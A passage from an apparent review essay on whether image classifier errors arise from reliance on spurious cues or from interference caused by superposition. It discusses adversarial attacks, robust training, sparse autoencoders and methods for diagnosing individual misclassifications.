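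| Attack, with a limit of 8/255 | Success on the attacked network | Success on a newly trained network | Clean accuracy after training on the attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The 2.5% accuracy is below chance because the network learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels. It gave the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat, to 75.9% of unaltered test pictures.

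*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), written by the group behind the original experiment, accepts that such attacks exist. The group said it had never meant that fragile features cause all adversarial examples, only that fixing a network's quirks would not remove the ones they cause.

An accidental overlap specific to one network would behave like Nakkiran's attacks, but so would other faults, so an attack that doesn't exploit a useful feature isn't necessarily caused by interference. In another of his experiments, a network had to separate nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust when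 training stopped after one pass through the data. The fault came from memorising wrong labels, and the task didn't require the network to store many features.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds of attack are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different seeds and measured how far each attack shifted the copies' average output. They divided this shift by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A result near 1 means the copies respond as if the picture had changed class, and a result near 0 means the attack works on a flaw the copies do not share. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

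| Limit on the change | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Weak attacks often exploit flaws specific to one network, while strong ones mostly change features that all the copies use. SAM reduced attacks on network-specific flaws, but it did not increase the average change needed to manipulate the shared features.

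However, Crawford and colleagues' measure can't separate interference from reliance. In the toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, when the data determined which features overlapped, attacks transferred between seeds almost every time. The measure would count those attacks as using features of the data, although they exploit superposition. Conversely, if only some seeds learn a useful cue, an attack on that cue could look like a flaw specific to one model.

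### How an attack can exploit overlap

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. An attacker can raise the readout of one feature by slightly changing every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. Suppose a layer stores 100 features in random directions in 20 dimensions, and the attacker can move the vector of feature strengths by a distance of 1. Changing only the target feature raises its readout by 1, while spreading the change over all 100 features in proportion to their overlaps with the target raises it by about 2.4.

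Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in both directions, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They first trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, because sparser data leads to more superposition. They then attacked each network with changes to the input that were 10% as long as the average input. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs.

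Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, which could affect vulnerability by itself. Gorton and Lewis argue that this effect should work against their result, because sparser inputs activate fewer features and so give an attack fewer paths through the ReLUs.

They then reversed the experiment by training new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In the examples they compared, the average overlap in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one. Some robust networks also withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

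### The evidence from a real image classifier

Nobody can count the true features of a network trained on photographs, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to measure superposition indirectly. They trained SAEs on the output of each of the four main stages in four ImageNet classifiers, one with ordinary training and three adversarially trained against attacks of increasing size. With the same number of active features allowed, the SAEs reconstructed the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because when a layer holds more features, an SAE has more to represent and more overlaps to separate.

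They say they can think of no other explanation, but the robust classifiers' activations may simply vary in only a few directions. Strong weight decay can cause this. Such activations would also be easy to reconstruct, and the network's features could overlap more, not less. Measuring how many directions the activations vary in would help to rule this out.

Gorton and Lewis also counted active SAE features in 100,000 pictures before and after an attack. FGSM is a simple, single-step attack.

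| Part of the network | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD increased the number of active features in the last stage by a factor of 2.8, as one would expect if it adds up many small overlaps. But the SAEs were trained on unaltered images and might need extra features to reconstruct any unusual activation. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help test this. FGSM increased that count by only 2%, so the large increase comes from one strong attack and does not hold for attacks in general.

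The paper calls its network ResNet-18 but gives the widths of its four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. Those are the widths of ResNet-50, and ResNet-18's last stage has a width of only 512, so either the name or the widths must be wrong. This matters because, of the two, only ResNet-18 is too narrow to keep all its class directions perpendicular. If the network was ResNet-50, any crowding in its last stage must come from other features.

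The larger limitation is that Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real classifier and see whether its robustness changed. They showed only that training for robustness changes an indirect measure of superposition. They acknowledge that superposition may be one of several causes of adversarial examples and that they cannot determine from their experiments how much it contributes. Ilyas and colleagues' account could also explain this result, since a network that stops using fragile features has fewer features to store.

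### Does robust training drop the fragile features?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi connects the two accounts by arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which reduces superposition because the remaining features need less room. Elimadi tested this in the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions.

In the main experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 strong features by 6 and those of 70 weak features by 0.2, and called the weak ones non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

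The perfect match is less surprising given the size of the attack, which was 10% of the average input length. At 90% sparsity, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value of nearly 6. The average input length is then about 9.4, so the attack can change a feature by about 0.94. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack can erase it or create a false one with almost five times its maximum value. Keeping such a feature is of little use in adversarial training.

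Weak features also affect the loss less. Missing one adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the network dropped these features because they were fragile or because they were both fragile and unimportant. Giving errors on the weak features more weight in the loss could separate the two explanations. The toy network also has no labels, so its weak features are not "useful" in the sense of predicting a class. Elimadi acknowledges that they only approximate the definition of Ilyas and colleagues.

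Another of Elimadi's experiments avoids this problem by giving all the features the same strength. Adversarial training still made the network drop more of them, which supports the link between fewer features and less superposition. It also shows that a network may drop features even when none was designed to be more fragile than the others. Elimadi reports that the dropped features had the more harmful overlaps. That comparison is hard to interpret because a dropped feature's direction vector has almost zero length, so the overlap measured after scaling it up may mostly reflect leftover noise.

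### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the overlaps predict what an attack will do. In their toy classifier, Wₑ is again the matrix that compresses the input, and w is the direction along which the network reads a class's score. If an attack adds δ to the input, the score of the target class t changes relative to the score of the true class s by:

(w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ

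For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). The best attack therefore changes each input i in proportion to vᵢ · (w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input.

The earlier example with a teapot, an accordion and coral shows what this means. Suppose the network reads and stores each of them along the same direction, and an attacker wants an accordion to become "teapot". Before scaling, the best changes are:

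| Feature | With the original overlaps | With perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| Teapot | +0.7 | +1 |
| Accordion | −0.7 | −1 |
| Coral | +1.12 | 0 |

The attack adds more coral than teapot, because coral both raises the teapot's score and lowers the accordion's. If the picture starts with an accordion of strength 1, the label changes to "teapot" once the picture contains 0.78 accordion, 0.35 coral and 0.22 teapot, even though the accordion is still by far the strongest feature. If the feature directions were perpendicular, the label would change only when the picture contained more teapot than accordion, and then "teapot" would be correct.

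This example also makes the experiment with mislabelled pictures harder to interpret. An attack that exploits overlap still adds a little real evidence for the target class, in this case 0.22 of teapot, so a new network trained on such pictures could learn something true about teapots. Its success would show that the attack contained useful features, but not that those features alone had changed the first network's answer. Gorton and Lewis make the related suggestion that attacks combine interference with parts of the network that are useful in themselves.

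Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with attacks PGD found. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30, compared with about 0 for random changes. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the network barely changed the similarity in the two larger cases. Two methods that do not use the network's exact gradients matched the predictions less closely, at 0.79 and 0.55 in the largest network.

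A close match between the PGD attacks and the formula is partly expected, because PGD follows the gradient and, in a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the score difference. The formula would also hold if the directions were perpendicular, so the match alone doesn't show interference. The attacks also changed inputs belonging to unrelated classes and stopped working when the researchers removed the bottleneck, which is better evidence for interference.

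For each successful attack on a photograph, Stevinson and colleagues estimated how much the change in pixels raised or lowered each class score. They also predicted these effects from the overlaps in the last layer alone, using w_c · (w_t − w_s) for each class c, and correlated the predictions with the estimates. They left out the true and target classes because any successful attack must affect them. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps predicted.

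| Dimensions as a share of classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.16 | 0.34 |

These are results for vision transformers with a limit of 2/255. A ResNet-50 showed the same trend on CIFAR-10, from 0.80 down to 0.33.

Overlap therefore affects how an attack changes the other classes' scores, particularly in a narrow layer. With only two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten scores, so pushing the picture from one class towards another has to move most of the other scores in a predictable way. But this doesn't show that overlap makes the attack possible. As the CIFAR-10 correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16, the networks remained almost equally easy to attack. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, and that an attack will use whichever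 weakness requires the smallest change.

Stevinson and colleagues also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues say fragility depends on how easily a small change to the image can reverse the feature's link with the label. Stevinson and colleagues say the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the label. Each account could be true of different features.

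### What carries over to ordinary photographs

An attack searches for the combination of features that interferes most, whereas the features in an ordinary photograph aren't chosen to interfere. If 50 features of strength 1 are active in random directions in 512 dimensions, their overlaps with another feature mostly cancel, so they typically shift its readout by only about 0.3. If an attacker could choose 50 features whose overlaps all had the same sign, the shift would be about 1.8. A network can therefore be easy to attack through interference and still make few interference errors on ordinary pictures.

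Fragile features may prevent more ordinary errors than they cause. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%. This drop does not favour either explanation, because accuracy would fall whether adversarial training removed connections that helped in training or made the network store fewer features to reduce overlap.

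Robustness to small changes also does not protect a network from relying on large, visible cues. Neuhaus and colleagues found the hummingbird feeder cue in a robust network, and that network scored lowest on their test of such cues. A feeder is a misleading cue that no tiny change to the pixels will remove.

Crawford and colleagues' other check would also be of little use for diagnosing the teapot error. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to attacked pictures. Pictures altered by ordinary attacks kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but those altered by attacks designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the correct label usually returned. If an ordinary photograph loses its wrong label after a slight crop, the cause may be a similarly delicate pattern of pixels. The accordion and the coral would both still be visible after a flip or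 a small rotation, so an interference error between them should survive, as should a feeder error.

Learning from wrong labels may be a more useful idea, because it also works without an attack. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unmodified pictures that all had the wrong label, and it still performed well above chance on the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. If it labels a horse on grass "frog", a second network trained on that label can learn to associate green with frogs, and this association often holds for real frogs.

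A researcher could apply this to a single kind of error by training a new network on the mislabelled photographs and testing it on correctly labelled ones. Training on photographs of feeders labelled "hummingbird" should help the network recognise real hummingbirds, since many of them appear with feeders, but training on photographs of accordions with coral labelled "teapot" should not help it recognise teapots. These are predictions, and the second would be hard to test with found photographs because accordions so rarely appear with coral. Generated pictures could supply more examples, as long as the first network also labelled them "teapot".

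## Can measuring internal features settle which kind an error is?

The two kinds of error differ in whether the connection behind them lowered the training loss. In principle, finding that connection and checking whether it did should tell them apart. But this requires an accurate list of the network's features, and the tools that produce such lists have faults that can make one kind of error look like the other.

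### Diagnosing a single error

An ideal diagnosis of one mislabelled picture would go like this:

1. List the features that are active in the picture.
2. Calculate how much each feature adds to the score of the wrong class, and to its lead over the right one.
3. Switch off each feature inside the network, then pairs of features, and note when the right label returns.
4. Check whether the responsible connection lowered the loss on the training pictures in which its feature was active.

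The table shows what the definitions predict for the two running examples.

| Step | Bee on a feeder | Accordion beside coral |
|---|---|---|
| List | A feeder is active | An accordion and coral are active, and neither has anything to do with teapots |
| Trace | The feeder adds most of the lead | The accordion and the coral each add part of the teapot's score |
| Switch off | Removing the feeder restores "bee" | Removing either object restores a correct label |
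| Check the training pictures | The connection lowered the loss | The connection never lowered the loss |

Only the check against the training pictures follows directly from the definitions. Two weak cues that training rewarded could produce the same tracing and switching results as the accordion and coral, and editing the picture has the same limitation. Tracing is still necessary because a network has millions of connections and the researcher has to know which one to check.

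In the last layer, feature i adds aᵢ (vᵢ · (u_wrong − u_right)) to the wrong class's lead over the right one, where each u is a class's list of weights. A feature's contribution therefore depends on which class counts as right. In the three-feature example, the teapot's lead over the accordion is 0.42. The coral feature adds 1.12 to this lead and the accordion feature subtracts 0.7, so coral appears to be the only cause of the error. If the right class is "coral reef" instead, the accordion feature appears to be the only cause. The coral and accordion features each add 0.3 to the teapot's score itself, so a researcher should trace that score as well as the lead.

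The two kinds are harder to tell apart if the overlap is in an earlier layer, because the last layer may contain an active teapot feature even though the picture shows no teapot. The connection from that feature to the class "teapot" is useful in training, so checking it alone would wrongly suggest reliance. The researcher has to trace backwards until every feature on the list is something visible in the picture. The exact formula for a connection's effect on the loss covers only connections into the class scores, so to measure the effect of an earlier connection, the researcher would have to remove it and rerun the rest of the network on the training pictures.

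### Tracing an error to training pictures

Data attribution could help with the last step. It estimates how much a network's output on one picture would change if particular training pictures had been left out. The direct method is to retrain the network without them. About 30% of the hummingbird training pictures show at least part of a feeder, so a researcher could leave out those roughly 400 pictures and see whether the network then labels the bee correctly. Retraining once for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures would take far too long, so most attribution methods approximate the effect, often from the gradients of the loss.

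For the bee error, the most influential pictures should be of hummingbirds at feeders. For the teapot error, pictures of teapots should still have some influence because they determine the direction of the teapot class, but those pictures should not contain accordions or coral. Leaving ordinary pictures of coral out of training should make the teapot error worse, because each one slightly weakens the connection from coral to "teapot".

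Data attribution needs no list of features, so it is a useful check on the other steps. However, its estimates can be rough for large networks, and it does not show which property of the influential pictures mattered. For example, many hummingbird pictures contain red flowers, so either the bird or the flowers could have influenced the classifier. No study seems to have used data attribution to separate the two kinds of error.

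### Switching features off in vision transformers

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) carried out parts of this diagnosis on real photographs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on CLIP's activations for ImageNet pictures. They also trained a simple classifier on CLIP's output to recognise 200 bird species, which it did with 79.9% accuracy. Because an SAE never reproduces activations perfectly, they recorded the part it missed, changed one feature, and added the missing part back. Any change in the label therefore came from the edit rather than from poor reconstruction.

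When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed the label of a tropical kingbird to grey kingbird, and they give two more examples. In all four, the original label was correct and the bird had the suppressed feature. The examples show that these features affect the label, but not why a classifier makes a mistake. They chose the examples by hand and did not report how often such edits change a label.

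They also suppressed features in a model that labels each part of a scene. Without its "sand" feature, the model labelled a beach as earth and water, and its labels for the rest of the scene hardly changed. They took this as evidence that the features work independently in practice, which would mean there is little interference. But a few chosen scenes can't rule out rare harmful combinations, and in another scene, suppressing a "car" feature also removed a van.

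Kim and colleagues, who improved a network's score on misleading cues by removing one feature for each of seven classes, came closer to a full diagnosis. They traced the score of a single picture per class backwards through the layers, keeping the three most important features in each layer. The last-layer feature for "freight car", for example, drew on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers then picked out the misleading cue by eye.

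In a test on 1,500 ImageNet pictures, the traced features accounted for 94% of the class score in the ImageNet classifier, averaged over selections of different sizes, compared with 30% for randomly chosen features. The connections between the features were less certain. Switching off the traced features in one layer weakened those in later layers by about 55%, but switching off randomly chosen features still weakened them by 36%.

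Removing the cue that Kim and colleagues had found in one picture worked almost as well as SpuFix, which uses all the training pictures of a class (0.904 compared with 0.917). The feature therefore represented something common to many pictures. But they chose classes whose cues were already known, so they confirmed known cases of reliance rather than deciding whether an unexplained error came from reliance or interference.

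Removing a single feature may also be too small a change. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, concludes that the information behind a label is often spread over several features and parts of the picture. The study examined a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Some features mixed several things, such as one that responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to the area around the engine, and only on Boeing 737s. Sharma compared suppressing each of eight chosen features with suppressing a random one and with passing the activations through the SAE unchanged. Any diagnosis should include such controls.

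### A component that responds to text on X-rays

A network can also respond strongly to a misleading cue without that cue causing its errors. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 attention heads of a vision transformer, which determine which parts of a picture it combines. They used 200 chest X-rays, many of which had text stamped in a corner. In one X-ray, one head put 35% of its attention on a single patch containing text, out of 196 patches.

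In 123 of the 200 X-rays (62%), this head put more than twice as much attention on the corner as on the centre. To test whether the text was responsible, Muhumuza and Kalenzi filled in the corner with realistic tissue. The head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected X-rays and stayed about the same in the others (0.99).

They then switched off the head in a classifier trained to diagnose chest conditions:

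| Heads switched off | Labels changed, affected X-rays | Labels changed, other X-rays | p-value for a difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head that attends to text | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| That head and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

If the head made the classifier rely on the text, switching it off should have changed more labels in the affected X-rays, but it did not. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the same information in many other places, so removing a few heads leaves the shortcut intact. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the text has little effect on the diagnosis. Their evidence that the text matters comes from the head's attention, not from the labels the classifier returns. The first row is also based on only ten changed labels.

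The researchers found that the head already behaved this way in a network trained only on ImageNet-21k, so it is probably a general detector of sharp contrast. Training all the layers on X-rays raised the number of affected images from 123 to 125, too small a change to show that training rewarded attention to the text. Recording the diagnosis before and after filling in the corner would have been a more direct test. The study does not identify a wrong label that depends on the text, so it has no error to classify as interference or feature reliance.

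### Predicting failures from features

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, asked whether active features can reveal that CLIP's label is wrong. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on CLIP's activations, kept the 300 most active features for each picture, and trained a second network to sort CLIP's answers into four groups: correct answers, ordinary errors, errors on corrupted pictures, and errors under attack. They then trained the SAE and the second network together, so the SAE learned features that help predict errors.

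On ImageNet, the system chose the right group 73.0% of the time. When it only had to separate errors from correct answers, it ranked a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer 81.4% of the time. The figure was 77.6% for the best earlier method tested and 64.6% for a version that used CLIP's activations without an SAE.

Ma and colleagues listed the 1,000 most frequently active features in each group to see what changes when CLIP fails. They counted a feature as class-specific if the ten images that activated it most came from few classes.

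| CLIP's answers | Class-specific features | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 703 | 297 |
| Ordinary errors | 586 | 414 |
| Errors on corrupted pictures | 616 | 384 |
| Errors under attack | 627 | 373 |

The number of class-specific features correlates with failure but doesn't show which kind of error occurred. The groups are defined by where the pictures came from, and an ordinary error could be reliance, interference or a confusion between two similar dogs. The count also doesn't show whether the class-specific features belong to the right class. A feeder feature would probably count as class-specific, because feeders appear only with hummingbirds, so the bee error might not look unusual. Part of the difference may also come from the mix of classes, since classes that are hard to tell apart produce more errors and probably share more features.

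CLIP had labelled a truck "automobile", and Ma and colleagues corrected the error by switching off features associated with "automobile" until the label changed to "truck". Like SpuFix, this method would work equally well for either kind of error.

### How a faulty list of features can mislead

All of these methods except the study of attention heads depend on SAEs, which can miss the features that matter most for interference. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. An SAE that found exactly the most common 8% would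 miss every feature present in less than about 3% of the examples. Each ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the training pictures, so an SAE could easily miss a feature for accordions.

Even an SAE with a complete list of features can give the wrong answer for an interference error, because its input is the same crowded activations that the network's later layers use. In the three-feature example, where an accordion and coral together look the same as a faint teapot, an SAE would list only the teapot, because it is trained to use few active features. To a researcher, it would look as though the network had detected something like a teapot. An SAE trained on an earlier layer, where the two objects may still be separate, could reveal the mistake.

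SAEs can also create overlap that the network does not have. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial features stored in perpendicular directions, with an average of two features active at a time. An SAE that could use two features recovered them all correctly, but one that could use only 1.8 on average mixed a little of one feature into the directions for others. The mixing was positive for features that tended to occur together and negative for features that tended not to.

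Negative mixing closely resembles the arrangement behind the teapot error. If accordions and coral rarely occur together, an SAE might subtract one-fifth of the coral direction from its accordion direction. The two directions would then appear to overlap by about −0.20, even if the network stored them perpendicularly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features. Their evidence comes from toy models and language models, but the mathematical reason is general. An SAE allowed too few active features can reproduce the activations more accurately by mixing correlated features.

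Conversely, an SAE could hide overlap that training may have rewarded, such as the overlap between the features for water jets and fireboats. Costa and Tolooshams show that certain restrictions on an SAE push the directions of features that are often active together towards perpendicular. SAEs with fewer restrictions preserve more of this overlap, so two SAEs trained on the same network can give different estimates of how much its features overlap.

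Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well in evaluations even when it splits one feature into several. Suppose that "hummingbird" starts 1 point behind "bee" and the feeder adds 1.2, so "hummingbird" leads by 0.2. If the SAE splits the feeder into three parts that add 0.4 each, switching off any one of them restores "bee", and no single part is enough to cause the error. A simple reliance error would then look like one that needs three features at once.

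Absorption could mislead the check against the training pictures. Bal describes earlier work on language models in which a general SAE feature stayed inactive because a more specific one had taken over its role. In a vision network, an SAE might have one feature for feeders and another for hummingbirds at feeders. Only the general feature would be active for the bee, while only the specific one would be active for the training pictures of hummingbirds. A researcher would then find almost no training pictures that supported the connection from "feeder" to "hummingbird" and wrongly conclude that the connection was accidental.

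Bal's own experiments found a fault that particularly affects features stored in opposite directions. In a toy model, a well-trained SAE seemed to recover 22 features, but for two of them the matching SAE feature never became active when the real feature was present. In a badly trained SAE, this happened for 17 of 22. Both failures in the well-trained SAE involved features from opposite pairs. One SAE direction matched both features in a pair if its sign was ignored, but it could become active for only one of them. Switching it off therefore had no effect on the other feature, although increasing or decreasing it by hand did. If accordions and coral were stored this way, a researcher might switch off the supposed coral feature, see no change, and rule out coral as a cause.

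### Do successful edits validate the features?

A feature may not be real even if switching it off changes the label in a sensible way. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on language models by forcing each SAE direction to stay close to a random starting direction, with an overlap of at least 0.8. These restricted SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of whether edits could change one fact about a subject without changing others, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs. Their features were also nearly as easy to describe in words (0.87 compared with 0.90).

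The restriction still leaves room for learning, because a direction with an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point can also have an overlap of 0.6 with a real feature. When the directions were random and completely fixed, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Even so, the restricted SAE's result shows that a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited direction is one of the network's own features. In a brief comparison on CLIP, some features from trained SAEs were clearer than those from random ones, but many others remained ambiguous. A careful investigator could repeat a diagnosis with a restricted SAE as a control. If the verdict stays the same, it doesn't depend on learning the features properly and is weak evidence about the kind of error.

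People can also misread what an SAE feature represents. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the parts of images where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, showed that in a vision transformer those parts are often not what activates the feature, because the network mixes information from the whole image. One feature appeared to respond to open mouths but also required eyes and a nose. Covering either the eyes or the nose would remove an error that depends on such a feature, which would look like interference between two features even though the network uses a single face detector. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found that the most strongly activating images are especially unhelpful for telling similar categories apart. Their method instead increases or decreases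 a feature and turns the altered activations back into an image, so that people can see what changed.

### Features with more than one dimension

Another difficulty is that a visual feature may not be a single direction. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a method that groups directions into blocks, so one feature can occupy several dimensions. They applied it to the vision network DINOv3. Each block could use up to 16 dimensions, but most of the 32,000 features they found used between two and four. One block represents arches, for example, and different positions within it correspond to different parts of an arch. A method that looks for blocks will tend to find them, but *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), the full paper on this work, also reports that blocks describe the activations more compactly than single directions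 do.

The clearest example is InceptionV1's curve detectors, each of which responds to a particular orientation. Fel and colleagues found that these detectors, and the SAE features for curves, are fragments of one continuous feature that varies with a curve's orientation. If orientation is laid out on a circle, the directions for two curves 20 degrees apart have an overlap of 0.94. These directions represent neighbouring values of the same feature, so their overlap is not interference between unrelated features, although the usual measure would count it as extremely strong interference.

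Treating such a feature as a set of separate directions would exaggerate the number of overlapping features. Switching off one direction would also remove only part of the feature, so an error might remain even if the feature had caused it. A better diagnosis would switch off whole blocks and measure the overlap between them. Interference could still occur if two unrelated blocks, such as one for accordions and one for teapots, shared some dimensions.

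### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of misclassified photographs and measured, for each one, whether the connections responsible had lowered the training loss. That would show how many ordinary errors belong to each kind. A ResNet-50 with 75.9% accuracy misclassifies about 12,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures. A random sample of 400 of them would estimate the share of each kind to within about 5 percentage points, if every diagnosis were correct.

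The diagnosis would first have to be tested on errors with a known cause. A researcher could create reliance errors by adding a coloured sticker to most training pictures of one class, then placing the sticker on pictures of other classes. To create interference errors, the researcher could add a narrow bottleneck to the same network, as Wilkinson and Anley did with handwritten digits, and select combinations of objects that fail only when the bottleneck is present. A third group could be confusions between similar dog breeds, which should usually count as neither. If the procedure sorted these errors correctly without using information about their causes, and gave the same answers with several different SAEs, its results on ordinary photographs would be much more credible.
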